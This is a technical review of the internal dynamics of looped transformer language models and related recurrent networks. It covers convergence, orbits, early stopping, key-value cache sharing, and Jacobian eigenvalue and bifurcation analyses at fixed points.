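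They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the paths of all the tokens in a sequence. They plotted individual tokens along the first six directions, two at a time. Many paths converged to a point. In a math question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", the state of the token "3" quickly began to circle in all three plots. In the unsafe question, the state of "wrong" moved steadily in one direction in one of the plots, a kind of path that Geiping and colleagues call a slider.

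Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, because other researchers had found periodic patterns in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic. The comparison is loose, because in a periodic code for numbers the position on the circle indicates the number, while in Huginn the position changes at every loop even though the "3" in the question stays a 3. An orbit could still encode the number in its size or speed, but that would be a different code. They also often saw orbits on words such as "makes" and "thinks", which they connect with the structure of the response.

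They suggest that the steady movement of sliders could count the loops. Huginn trained with random loop counts, so a counter would record how many loops had passed but not how many remained, and it is unclear what the model would gain from that. Both suggestions are hypotheses based on the shapes of the paths. To test the counting hypothesis, one could shift a drifting state forward or backward along its path and check whether the model then behaves as if it had run more or fewer loops.

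### How often states fail to settle

Blayney and colleagues measured the four models on 256 random problems from GSM8K. For each layer, they tracked the distance between its current state and its state at loop 128. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae settled rapidly, but Ouro kept drifting.

Ouro's steps became small, but this doesn't establish convergence, because small steps in a consistent direction can still carry the state a long way. Ouro normalizes its state after every loop, so the state can't grow without limit and its drift must mostly change the direction of the vectors. Ouro is the only one of the four models that doesn't inject the input, which fits the theory, but it also differs from the others in its normalization and its fixed loop count.

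Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the GSM8K test set to find out how common Huginn's orbits and sliders are. Their detector computes the cosine similarity between a token's state after each loop and its final state. If at least 90% of these similarities are 0.95 or higher, the token counts as settled. Otherwise, the detector removes any linear trend from the similarities and looks for a wave with at least two cycles and a trough-to-peak height of at least 0.05. A token with such a wave counts as an orbit. A token without one counts as a slider if its similarity rises by at least 0.05 over the run.

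The results for Huginn depend on the system prompt, the text placed before each problem:

| System prompt | Tokens that did not settle | Tokens in orbit | Problems with at least one unsettled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long description of a persona | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Same length, but only padding tokens | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |

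Geiping and colleagues used the long persona prompt for their orbit plots, so their examples come from the setting where Blayney and colleagues found orbits most often. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, which suggests that the prompt's content matters as well as its length. In retrofitted Llama, the share of unsettled tokens rounded to 0.00% with every prompt.

Blayney and colleagues chose the detector's thresholds by eye and warn that the exact rates depend on them. The threshold for settling is also generous, since a cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. A state can circle a center of length 1, in a plane at right angles to it, with a radius of up to 0.16 and still count as settled. The percentages therefore describe only large orbits. A PCA plot can be scaled to show much smaller ones, so the two groups' findings are compatible. Large orbits are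 rare in Huginn, but small ones may be common.

Labels for individual layers call for the same caution, because the detector often labeled a token as settled at one layer of the block when it orbited at another. At a true fixed point of the whole array, every layer would be settled, so some of these labels probably come from orbits that are below the detector's threshold at one layer and above it at the next. A token can also be settled at one layer but moving at the next, where attention mixes in other tokens that are still changing.

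### Loops in principal-component plots

PCA can produce curves that look like orbits when nothing is circling. Consider a random walk in which every step has the same length and an independent random direction. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the $k$-th principal component of the path is close to a multiple of

$$\cos(\pi k t/T)$$

at step $t$ of $T$. The first component accounts for about 61% of the variation and the second for about 15%. Plotting the first against the second gives a smooth arc. Plotting the third against the fourth gives a curve that crosses itself three times, although the walk itself does not return to where it was.

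The number of turns helps distinguish an orbit from a random walk. The $k$-th principal component of a random walk completes only $k/2$ cycles, so the first six complete at most three each, however long the walk. A random walk therefore can't explain a state that circles many times at a steady pace. Geiping and colleagues also fitted the components to all the tokens together, so the directions didn't depend on one token's path alone. They saw similar paths when they restarted the model from other random states. Blayney and colleagues' detector doesn't use PCA, but it requires only two cycles, so a wandering path might sometimes pass.

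A more direct test for an orbit uses the full state. If the orbit repeats every $p$ loops, the distance between $s_i$ and $s_{i+p}$ should be small relative to the orbit's width for every $i$ late in the run. A random walk fails this test even when its PCA plot looks like an orbit.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, found that the steps within a looped block became shorter over training and increasingly orthogonal to one another. They describe small refinements inside a looped block and a larger shift from one block to the next. They call the larger shift "drift", but it comes from switching to a block with different weights and is not drift across loops. As Blayney and colleagues point out, the model in that study has several separate looped blocks of one or two layers each, unlike Huginn or Ouro.

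Consecutive steps at right angles are consistent with both a spiral that turns 90 degrees per loop and a random walk in many dimensions. They rule out a straight approach, where steps point the same way, and a simple alternation, where they point in opposite directions. Comparing steps two loops apart would distinguish the spiral from the random walk, because those steps point in opposite directions in the spiral but are still roughly at right angles in the random walk.

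### Tokens settle at different times

Huang and colleagues measured when each token in Huginn settles. They defined a token's convergence depth as the first loop from which its vector changes by less than 2% per loop for the rest of the run. Some tokens settled before others that came earlier in the text, and position correlated only weakly with convergence depth (0.14).

A token can meet the 2% threshold while the earlier tokens it attends to are still moving, if it gives them little attention or if their movement has little effect on it. It reaches an exact fixed point only if everything it depends on stops. The threshold is also imprecise, because the distance from a slowly settling state to its fixed point can be many times the length of its last step.

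Some tokens settle in fewer loops than others, so a model can stop early on them. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop once its next-token probabilities barely changed from one loop to the next (a KL divergence below 0.0005). Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics questions. It scored 5.56 on MTBench, a test of conversation, with early stopping and 5.63 without. Starting each new token from the previous token's final state, instead of from random noise, cut another one or two loops.

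A model can also stop looping when its state, rather than its prediction, stops changing. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) tested this on GSM8K in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, using Huginn limited to 16 loops, beyond which its accuracy was flat. Stopping each token separately gave higher accuracy than running every token for a fixed number of loops equal to the average, and accuracy held up down to an average of about 8 loops. Ouro, with its trained gate, performed well down to about 2.5 of its 4 loops. Gates that predicted the stopping point before the loop began did poorly.

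Stopping early reduces time less than it reduces loops, because a server processes many tokens at once and tokens that stop early leave gaps in the batch. Schwethelm and colleagues built a scheduler that can fill these gaps between loops. At selected stopping thresholds, it increased tokens generated per second by 30–37% for Huginn and 32–53% for Ouro. Huginn gained less partly because half of its distinct layers lie outside the loop and run for every token.

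Each stopping rule can fail in a different way. A rule based on the state may never stop on an orbiting token, even if the prediction is constant. A rule based on the prediction can stop while the state is still moving toward a different answer. Pappone and colleagues stop when the step changes little from one loop to the next, and report better results than with Geiping and colleagues' rule. Under steady drift, however, every step is the same, so such a rule could stop while the state is still moving.

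### Reusing the last loop's keys and values

Attention compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens and averages their values. When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A looped model normally stores a separate set for each loop, so a new token in its third loop reads the keys and values that earlier tokens produced in their third loop.

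If earlier tokens have settled, the keys and values from their last loop should be able to replace those from earlier loops. Schwethelm and colleagues tested this by letting each loop overwrite the previous loop's entries. They also tried keeping the first loop's entries separate and letting all later loops share a second set. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Cache | Huginn, 16 loops | Ouro, 4 loops |
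|---|---|---|
| Separate entries for every loop | 30.93% | 78.09% |
| One shared set | 32.52% | 0.23% |
| First loop separate, later loops shared | 32.83% | 72.40% |

Sharing a single set of keys and values across loops did not hurt Huginn's performance and made its cache 8.5 times smaller. Sharing helped considerably when Huginn ran few loops, and with nine loops, accuracy was 25.25% with a shared set and 12.43% with separate sets. A likely reason is that a new token can attend to the final states of earlier tokens from its first loop onward, instead of their unfinished states.

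Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between Huginn and Ouro to convergence, and they prove a limiting case. If the earlier tokens' keys and values converge, and the new token's update is a contraction for every set of keys and values it might read, then the new token reaches the same fixed point whether it reads them while they are still changing or only after they have converged. This is because later loops erase the effect of reading different keys and values at the start.

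Ouro's collapse to 0.23% is less clear evidence for this explanation than it appears. When the first loop kept its own keys and values and only the other three loops shared theirs, Ouro's score fell by less than six points. Much of the drop therefore comes from replacing the first loop's keys and values, which Ouro computes from plain token embeddings. A large change between the first and second loops would be enough to cause this, even in a model that settled afterward.

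Researchers also disagree about the size of the collapse. Zhu and colleagues, who trained Ouro, reported a score of 78.85% with a shared cache. Schwethelm and colleagues could not reproduce this and suggest that the original test shared cache entries only for generated tokens and kept separate ones for the prompt. But when Zhu and colleagues extended sharing to the prompt, the score fell by only about 10 points.

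Huang and colleagues' own models provide a better-controlled comparison, because they have the same design and differ in how training chose the number of loops. At 1.6 billion parameters, sharing cut GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2% in the model trained with exactly five loops, while accuracy rose from 44.1% to 47.6% in the model trained with Huginn's random loop counts.

Smaller models trained with exactly five loops often settle when run for much longer, but this is not enough for cache sharing, which requires the keys and values to be nearly interchangeable across the loops used in practice. A model that stops after five loops does not reach a fixed point that takes hundreds.

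### Do orbits compute anything?

A slow oscillation can delay settling even when the rest of the state is ready. Suppose that near a fixed point the state has an oscillating part $u$ and another part $e$:

$$u' = -0.95u, \qquad e' = 0.5e + u.$$

On its own, $e$ would fall below 1% of its starting size in 7 loops, but $u$ keeps pushing it back and forth. If both start at 1, $e$ takes 83 loops to fall below 0.01 and stay there, because it eventually shrinks at the same rate as $u$.

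Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, found this effect in two puzzle solvers, FPRM and HRM. Near its solutions, FPRM's slowest oscillation flips sign at almost every step. HRM's slowest oscillation turns by a median of 3.9 degrees per step, or about 92 steps per full turn. A spiral this slow could easily look like a lasting orbit in a short run.

Park and Rusch waited until a state was close to its fixed point, removed only the oscillating part, and let the original network continue. In both FPRM and HRM, settling time then fell by about the amount the linear calculation predicted, and FPRM's decoded answer stayed the same. Removing the slowest oscillation's contribution reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM. Late oscillation therefore seems mostly to delay settling in these models.

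Oscillation before the model's answer stabilizes may help accuracy. In a second experiment, Park and Rusch halved the alternating part of every update in FPRM, starting either before or after the answer had stabilized. Starting early lowered final accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points when they removed a similar amount of movement in a non-oscillating direction. Starting late had no effect.

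The experiment is only weak evidence that the oscillating direction matters more than other directions, because the confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.6 points to a loss of 13.1 for the early intervention, and from no loss to a loss of 2.8 for the control. Even if the direction does matter more, the oscillation itself might not be the reason, since the same direction could carry useful corrections that happen to overshoot.

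A model can also be designed so that some changes in its state don't affect its answer. Park and Rusch built a puzzle solver called QRR that treats each token's vector as a list of complex numbers. Rotating all of a token's numbers by the same angle has no effect on the answer or the rest of the computation, so the state can keep rotating after everything else has settled. QRR stops when these rotations are the only changes left. On Sudoku-Extreme, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and gave a wrong answer in 0.1% of the cases where it stopped. FPRM settled on every puzzle, but its answer was wrong on 8.9% of them.

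Nobody has built this symmetry into Huginn, and the puzzle solvers have only 7 to 27 million parameters, so their results may not carry over to Huginn's orbits. The evidence from Huginn is observational. Blayney and colleagues examined the math problem with the largest orbit and found that the way each layer spread its attention hardly changed over the last 64 of 128 loops. This is weak evidence against the idea that a late orbit carries out successive steps of a calculation, since different steps would probably need information from different tokens. But attention can stay the same while the MLPs do something different at each loop.

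Park and Rusch's intervention could largely settle whether the orbit helps with arithmetic. One could reduce the circling part of the state at the "3" in the omelette question, both before and after Huginn's prediction stabilizes, and compare the effect with that of an equally large control change in another direction. If the orbit helps, reducing it before the prediction stabilizes should cause more arithmetic errors than the control change, and the effect should be weaker on questions without numbers.

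### Running past the trained loop count

Drift matters most when a model runs for more loops than it did in training. Extra loops leave a settled state and its prediction unchanged, but they keep moving a drifting state into regions the model did not encounter in training. Blayney and colleagues point to earlier results that fit this pattern. Ouro's accuracy falls beyond its four trained loops, while Huginn's stays constant or improves over a similar extension.

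Ouro and Huginn differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate drift. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained variants of the 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number sets the carry from one loop to the next. They used an average of 8 loops and a maximum of 16 in training, then tested the models with up to 128. With a carry of 0.25, the state's size and the perplexity stayed steady beyond 16 loops, but with a carry of 1, the state kept growing and the perplexity rose.

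This is good evidence that an unstable carry can make extra loops harmful, at least in a small model, but it doesn't show that extra loops are safe whenever the state settles. Huang and colleagues' fixed-depth models often settled in long runs even though their predictions got worse, and once a state reaches a poor fixed point, more loops won't improve it.

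## Linearizing the loop at a fixed point

Once a looped transformer has settled at a fixed point, researchers can analyze the Jacobian there, which is the step that made fixed points so useful for RNNs. In small loops, this has produced some very accurate predictions. In full-size language models, researchers have measured its eigenvalues but have not yet used them to explain how a model reaches an answer.

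### Finding a fixed point and checking it

Running the loop finds only fixed points that attract the state. Labovich observes that iteration practically never reaches a fixed point with an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value. Finding saddles therefore requires a root-finder, such as Broyden's method, or the optimizer researchers use for RNNs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), for example, started its search from six states for each of two rhythms and accepted a point if the next step was shorter than $10^{-5}$.

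Every method needs the same check, which is to measure the residual $r = R(s, e) - s$, the step that the loop would take next. Near a fixed point $s^\star$,

$$s^\star - s \approx (I - J)^{-1} r,$$

so a short step means that the state is close to the fixed point only if the inverse is not too large. Buehlmaier counts a fixed point as verified when the next step is less than a billionth of the length of the state. That sounds excessive, but a matrix with four entries shows why a strict limit helps.

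### Disturbances that grow before they die out

Buehlmaier's example is the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But one loop turns the disturbance $(0, 1)$ into $(5, 0.9)$, and $t$ loops turn it into

$$(5t \times 0.9^{t-1},\; 0.9^t).$$

The perturbation grows to about 19 times its original size by the ninth loop. It is still six times its original size after 32 loops, the number Huginn usually runs, and it takes 55 loops to shrink below its original size.

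The spectral radius, 0.9, is the long-run rate of decay. The spectral norm, about 5.2, is the largest growth possible in one loop. Some papers call it the operator norm or the largest singular value. The spectral radius and spectral norm are equal for a normal matrix, so a large gap between them is a sign of non-normality.

For this matrix,

$$(I - J)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 500 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

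If the second entry of the residual is 0.02, the first entry of the state is about 10 away from its final value. So a state that meets the 2% threshold Huang and colleagues used for Huginn's tokens isn't necessarily close enough to a fixed point to linearize the loop there.

Non-normality also makes the spectral radius harder to estimate. The usual method for large models is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $J$, rescaling it each time, and takes the factor by which the last multiplication changed the vector's length as the estimate. In the example, starting from $(0, 1)$, the estimate is 5.1 after one multiplication, 1.8 after two, 1.0 after ten and 0.92 after sixty. Stopping too early would make the stable fixed point look unstable.

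The Jacobian's maximum stretch over all directions may not matter if the state never moves in the direction that is stretched most. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) therefore compares this maximum, at each step, with how much the Jacobian stretches the direction in which the state is moving. A model's updates can shrink steadily even when a small perturbation in another direction would grow.

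### The spectra of small untrained loops

Buehlmaier measured the spectral radius and spectral norm in transformer blocks with random weights, using 16 tokens, each a vector of length 32. The state therefore has 512 numbers, few enough that the whole Jacobian fits in memory and its eigenvalues can be computed exactly. The table covers ten random blocks at each of five carries, where the carry is the fraction of the old state that the loop keeps. The radii are averages over the blocks that settled, and the norms come from one of those blocks.

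| Carry | Spectral radius (average) | Spectral norm (one block) | Blocks that did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.841 | 1.735 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.896 | 1.481 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.947 | 1.302 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.974 | 1.041 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 1.018 | 2 of 10 |

At every settled state, the Jacobian of the loop had a spectral radius below 1 and a spectral norm above 1. These fixed points attract nearby states, but some small disturbances grow before they shrink. A spectral norm test could not have shown that any of these loops would settle.

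Larger carries make the loop settle more slowly. At a spectral radius of 0.841, the slowest-decaying disturbance shrinks to 1% of its original size in about 27 loops. At 0.988, it takes about 380. Greater width also slows settling when the carry is high. With a carry of 0.9 and 100 random blocks per width, the average gap between the spectral radius and 1 fell from 0.021 for vectors of length 32 to 0.006 for vectors of length 256, and the average number of loops needed to settle rose from about 1,200 to 4,800.

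These blocks all used the same carry for every entry of the state. Buehlmaier also gave one entry a carry of 0.99 and the other 31 a carry of 0.5. The spectral radius was then 0.991, and the block took 1,535 loops to settle, compared with 168 when every entry had a carry of 0.5. The spectral norm was 0.992, so the rule that it exceeds 1 held only for uniform carries.

The architecture fixes some eigenvalues regardless of the weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each token's vector, so adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change the output of attention or the MLP. Only the carry acts on that constant, so a uniform carry of 0.9 gives each token an eigenvalue of exactly 0.9. A 16-token text then has 16 identical eigenvalues, which an analyst might mistake for a learned memory.

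Buehlmaier also gives a good reason to verify that a state is a fixed point before linearizing there. In the tests at different widths, 285 blocks settled, and all of them had a spectral radius below 1. Another 30 were still slowly settling when the run ended at 20,000 loops, and 18 of these had a spectral radius above 1 at their last states. Buehlmaier interprets these 18 as loops that had not finished settling, not as loops with unstable fixed points.

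### Eigenvalues don't show what attention moves between tokens

In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This limits what the eigenvalues of the loop map can reveal. Let $J_{ij}$ be the block of the Jacobian that says how the new vector of token $i$ depends on the old vector of token $j$. If $j$ comes later in the text than $i$, the block is zero, so for three tokens

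$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ J_{21} & J_{22} & 0 \\ J_{31} & J_{32} & J_{33} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks:

$$\det(J - \lambda I) = \det(J_{11} - \lambda I)\,\det(J_{22} - \lambda I)\,\det(J_{33} - \lambda I).$$

The eigenvalues are the values of $\lambda$ that make this zero, so they are the eigenvalues of $J_{11}$, $J_{22}$ and $J_{33}$ put together, and each belongs to one token. Buehlmaier proves this for any number of tokens and found that the full Jacobian's eigenvalues agreed with the combined set to within $4 \times 10^{-8}$ in an actual block.

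The blocks below the diagonal describe how a change in one token's vector affects another token through attention, and they have no effect on the eigenvalues. If the second entry in the two-entry matrix belongs to an earlier token and the first to a later one, the 5 is how strongly a change in the earlier token affects the later one. Replacing it with 0 or 500 would leave both eigenvalues at 0.9.

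Attention can still affect the eigenvalues indirectly. It helps determine where the fixed point is, and a token's diagonal block includes the effect of its query on the information it receives from other tokens. But we can't tell from the eigenvalues whether a change at token 3 affects token 40.

This makes eigenvalues much less useful for analyzing a causal looped transformer than an RNN. In RNNs, analysts look for eigenvalues close to 1 because those directions store information, and a few such directions explained how the sentiment networks worked. In a causal looped transformer, the eigenvalues measure only how long a disturbance to a token's vector persists in that same vector. Suppose the model answers a question by copying a name from one token to another. The copying happens through a block below the diagonal, so it could be the most important step in the computation without producing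 a large eigenvalue.

Eigenvectors contain some of the missing information. A left eigenvector for token 40 can have nonzero entries at earlier tokens, which measure how strongly changes there excite the corresponding mode. However, small errors can greatly change the eigenvectors of a strongly non-normal matrix.

The matrix $(I - J)^{-1}$ may be more useful. For two tokens, its lower-left block is

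$$(I - J_{22})^{-1} J_{21} (I - J_{11})^{-1}.$$

This measures how far the final vector of token 2 moves if something pushes token 1 by a small amount at every loop. It is 500 in the example and would be 0 without attention between the tokens.

The triangular structure makes the eigenvalues easier to compute. For Huginn and a text of 100 tokens, one could compute them from 100 diagonal blocks of about 28 million entries each, instead of a single matrix with 280 billion. This does not apply to models whose tokens all attend to one another, because the blocks above the diagonal are then not zero.

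### A fixed point that moves at every step

One of the most thorough fixed-point analyses of a large trained network with attention concerns the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), which is recurrent but not a transformer. The CTM classifies an image in 50 steps, called ticks. At each tick, its 4,096 neurons receive the output of attention over a fixed set of image features and exchange information through a shared layer. Each neuron then updates its activity using its own small network, which reads the neuron's recent inputs. The model also keeps running averages of how strongly pairs of neurons are active together, which determine where it attends next and which class it outputs.

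The averages and the recent inputs change at every tick, so the CTM never applies the same map to its neurons twice. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) therefore froze everything except the neurons' current activity. Doing this at 12 ticks for each of 256 images gave 3,072 ordinary maps. When Hannagan iterated them, 3,055 converged and the other 17 did not converge within 200 steps. Hannagan ran four of those 17 for 2,000 steps, and they still did not converge.

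At the fixed points, the spectral radius had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95. The spectral norm had a median of 3.2 and a maximum of 74, and where it exceeded 1, some small perturbations grew in one step. Random perturbations would have hidden this growth, because only a few directions grew and the average perturbation shrank to about 7% of its size in one step. Hannagan also restarted 192 of the maps from random states and from states belonging to other images, and all 3,456 runs ended at their map's original fixed point.

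In normal operation, the CTM applies each map only once before the map changes. With a spectral radius of 0.15, one step removes most of the distance to the current fixed point, but by then the fixed point has moved. The state therefore stays close to the previous tick's fixed point, at an average distance of 5.9, compared with 41.4 from the current one. Hannagan describes the state's path as a curve of fixed points that the network follows one tick late.

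The lag is not very surprising, since any strong contraction toward a moving target would produce it. The path of the fixed point is more informative. About 77% of its squared motion from tick to tick was common to all images. On a sample of 50 classes, a simple classifier identified the class with 82% accuracy from the fixed point at the first tick and 79% from the state. Images of different classes follow roughly the same curve, shifted sideways by different amounts.

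Attention also changed over time in much the same way for every image. Giving each image another image's attention queries reduced accuracy by only 7%, while freezing the query at its first value reduced it by 34%. But freezing the query preserved 97% of the fixed point's motion, so attention doesn't cause most of the movement along the curve.

The model computes its answer from running averages that depend on the different states along the path, not from a single fixed point. When Hannagan froze the neurons after tick 4 and let the running averages continue, accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28%. Freezing them after tick 10 or 20 reduced it to 2–3%.

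Some of the stability was there before training. An untrained CTM had a median spectral radius of 0.05. To isolate the effect of training on the recurrent part, Hannagan combined the trained image features with untrained recurrent weights, which gave 0.24. Training the recurrent weights lowered this to 0.15 but increased the ratio of spectral norm to spectral radius from about 7 to 23. So an attracting fixed point alone doesn't show that a network has learned to use it.

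### The Jacobian did not explain the traveling waves

The CTM's developers had noticed waves of activity traveling across its neurons with nothing outside the network driving them. The Jacobian $J$ seemed to explain these waves. Any square matrix can be written as $J = UTU^*$, where the columns of $U$ are orthogonal patterns of activity and $T$ is upper triangular. The diagonal of $T$ holds the eigenvalues of $J$, and the entries above it show how activity passes from one pattern to another.

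In the CTM, nearly all of the matrix was above the diagonal. The eigenvalues accounted for 2% of its squared size, compared with 14% for the version with untrained recurrent weights. This suggests a chain, in which each pattern excites the next and then dies away. If neurons early in the chain peaked before neurons late in it, the activity might look like a wave.

Hannagan tested this by ordering the neurons by their position in the chain. The rank correlation between position and time of peak activity was −0.08, so the neurons did not peak in that order. The proposed explanation is that the Jacobian changes at every tick, so no single chain lasts for the whole run. The chain also describes small departures from the fixed point, whereas most of the activity comes from the fixed point's location.

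The test has a weakness. The eigenvalues can be in any order along the diagonal of $T$, as Hannagan points out when discussing a plot of the matrix, and a different order gives a different chain. The result therefore counts more against the particular chain Hannagan tried than against Jacobian-based explanations in general. The argument that the Jacobian keeps changing is stronger evidence against them.

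Ordering the neurons by when their values peak along the fixed-point curve reproduces the wave. This is mostly because the state nearly copies the curve, one tick behind. The wave is therefore the movement of the fixed point, but Hannagan leaves open why the fixed point moves that way.

### Equal accuracy with different dynamics

The CTM's map changes at every tick. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) instead studied what happens to an ordinary loop when its input changes slightly. Each loop's state was a single vector of 16 numbers. The loop received a number $h$ as evidence and had to decide whether $h$ was positive or negative. In some training trials the evidence disappeared partway through, and the loop had to keep its decision. Kim trained fifteen networks, varying how often this happened, and all of them reached 100% accuracy on new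 examples.

A loop that can hold either of two answers normally has an attracting fixed point for each, with a saddle between them. Kim increased the evidence for "positive" and followed the fixed point for "negative". The networks fell into several groups.

In some cases, the fixed point and the saddle moved toward each other, merged and disappeared, which is called a fold. At the moment they merge, one eigenvalue of the Jacobian is exactly 1. Similarly, as a surface tilts, a dip and a low ridge next to it can move closer until they merge, and a ball resting in the dip rolls away.

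Other networks went through a Neimark–Sacker crossing, in which the fixed point survives but stops attracting the state. Two complex eigenvalues reach an absolute value of 1 together, so nearby states that used to spiral inward begin to spiral outward. In the network that Kim examined closely, this happened at $h = 0.0386$ with eigenvalues of $0.9886 \pm 0.1504i$, or about one turn every 42 loops. With slightly stronger evidence, the state circled within a limited region, and it escaped only when $h$ was about 29% larger.

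In a third group, the fixed point for the wrong answer remained at every level of evidence tested. Some networks had only one attracting fixed point to begin with.

A network's group depended more on its random starting weights than on the task. However often the evidence was set to disappear, networks with different starting weights fell into different groups. Changing that setting while keeping the same starting weights changed the group only twice. Of ten networks trained at one setting, five had folds, one had a Neimark–Sacker crossing, one kept both fixed points and three had a single attracting point. Eight of the ten were already in their final group after 250 training steps, although their loss later fell by a factor of 4 to 24.

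A mechanism found in one trained model may not appear in others trained on the same task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same line attractor in nearly all of their sentiment networks, but Kim's networks solved one very simple task with several mechanisms.

Nor does one Jacobian identify the mechanism. At rest, the networks with folds and those with Neimark–Sacker crossings had overlapping amounts of rotation in their Jacobians. Kim had to follow the eigenvalues as the evidence increased. To locate a fold exactly, Kim solved for the state $z$, the evidence $h$ and an eigenvector $v$ together:

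$$F(z; h) = z, \qquad (J - I)v = 0, \qquad v^\top v = 1.$$

With 16 entries in the state, this is 33 equations in 33 unknowns. A similar system appears in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026), which gives 51 computer-assisted proofs for small solvers of 4×4 sudokus. Each proof shows that a change to the embedded input makes an attracting fixed point with a wrong answer disappear in a fold.

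### How long a loop takes near a fold

Just past a fold, the old fixed point is gone but the state still slows down where it used to be. Let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which the evidence exceeds the value at the fold, and let $u$ be the position of the state along the one direction that matters. Close to the fold, the loop reduces to

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + g\varepsilon + bu_t^2.$$

Here $g$ measures how strongly the evidence pushes the state, and $b$ measures how sharply the map curves. Kim calculated both from derivatives of the trained network. Setting $g = b = 1$ gives the map $h \mapsto h + h^2 + a$, used earlier to illustrate the "ghost" of a fixed point.

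When $\varepsilon$ is negative, the map has fixed points at $u = \pm\sqrt{g|\varepsilon|/b}$. Its slope at the stable one is $1 - 2\sqrt{gb|\varepsilon|}$, so the gap $1 - \lambda$ between the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ and 1 shrinks as the square root of the distance to the fold.

When $\varepsilon$ is positive, there is no fixed point, and $u$ grows by $g\varepsilon + bu^2$ at each loop. If the steps are small, we can treat time as continuous. The number of loops needed to get from $u = 0$ to large values is then

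$$\tau = \int_0^\infty \frac{du}{g\varepsilon + bu^2} = \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt{gb}}\,\varepsilon^{-1/2}.$$

With $g = b = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 16 loops. Iterating the map directly takes 17 loops to pass 1. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 raises the predicted time to 157 loops, so evidence a hundred times closer to the fold takes ten times as many loops.

The distribution of solving times follows from this. Write $\tau = A\varepsilon^{-1/2}$. A problem is still unsolved after $N$ loops if $\varepsilon < A^2/N^2$. If the problems are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum $\varepsilon_{\max}$, the unsolved share is

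$$P(\tau > N) = \frac{A^2}{\varepsilon_{\max}N^2}.$$

Doubling the number of loops therefore cuts the number of unsolved problems to a quarter. A problem still unsolved after $N$ loops needs another $N$ loops on average.

Kim compared these predictions with seven networks that had folds. Some of these networks came from outside the original fifteen and had states of up to 20 numbers. Kim did not fit any quantity in the predictions to the solving times.

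| Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of $1 - \lambda$ just before the fold | 0.5 | 0.5004 ± 0.0019 |
| Size of $1 - \lambda$, relative to the prediction | 1 | 1.0016 ± 0.0082 |
| Exponent of the solving time just past the fold | −0.5 | −0.4997 ± 0.0092 |
| Size of the solving time, relative to the prediction | 1 | 1.006 ± 0.026 |
| Solving time multiplied by $1 - \lambda$, at equal distances on either side | $\pi \approx 3.142$ | 3.146 ± 0.017 |
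| Exponent of the unsolved share | −2 | −2.13 ± 0.20 |

The exponents alone are a weak test because every ordinary fold has the same ones. The sizes are a stronger test because they depend on derivatives of each trained network. The product in the fifth row is a particularly good check because $g$ and $b$ cancel, leaving $\pi$ for every network.

The $N^{-2}$ tail also depends on the choice of problems. Kim generated 84,000 problems whose evidence was spread evenly just beyond the fold. If real problems cluster closer to the fold, the unsolved share will fall more slowly. There is no reason to expect networks without a fold to follow the rule. In the network with a Neimark–Sacker crossing, Kim found no similar formula for the time the state took to escape.

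### Has anyone done this for a full-size language model?

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*. They measured the leading eigenvalues of Huginn's loop map to learn how rounding errors in stored keys and values affect the model's predictions, and they wrote down many of their hypotheses before running the tests. They used Arnoldi iteration, which estimates the largest eigenvalues from products of the Jacobian with a series of vectors.

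With enough iterations, the estimates converged for all 32 text-loop pairs from four texts. In the late loops, 10 of the 12 leading eigenvalues were below 1 in absolute value. The leading eigenvalue was negative in 10 of the 20 middle-loop pairs and 8 of the 12 late-loop pairs, so the slowest-fading disturbance often reverses direction at every loop. In a larger sample of 64 texts, nine had a real eigenvalue above 1 in at least one middle loop.

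In one text, the eigenvalues seemed to explain an actual error. Storing the keys and values less precisely changed one of Huginn's predictions, even though its top choices had not been nearly tied. Lu and colleagues traced the change to an error introduced in loop 8. In loops 10 to 22, the leading eigenvalue was between 1.04 and 1.23 wherever the estimate converged, and the error grew about sevenfold before it began to shrink.

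The explanation did not generalize. Across the 64 texts, the largest real part of the leading eigenvalues in the middle loops correlated only weakly with how much the effect of rounding exceeded the prediction for small errors (rank correlation 0.21). For the eigenvalues' absolute value, the correlation was −0.08. Lu and colleagues next predicted that an expanding loop would make errors in the shared weights reinforce one another from loop to loop, but on 16 texts the correlation had the opposite sign (−0.18).

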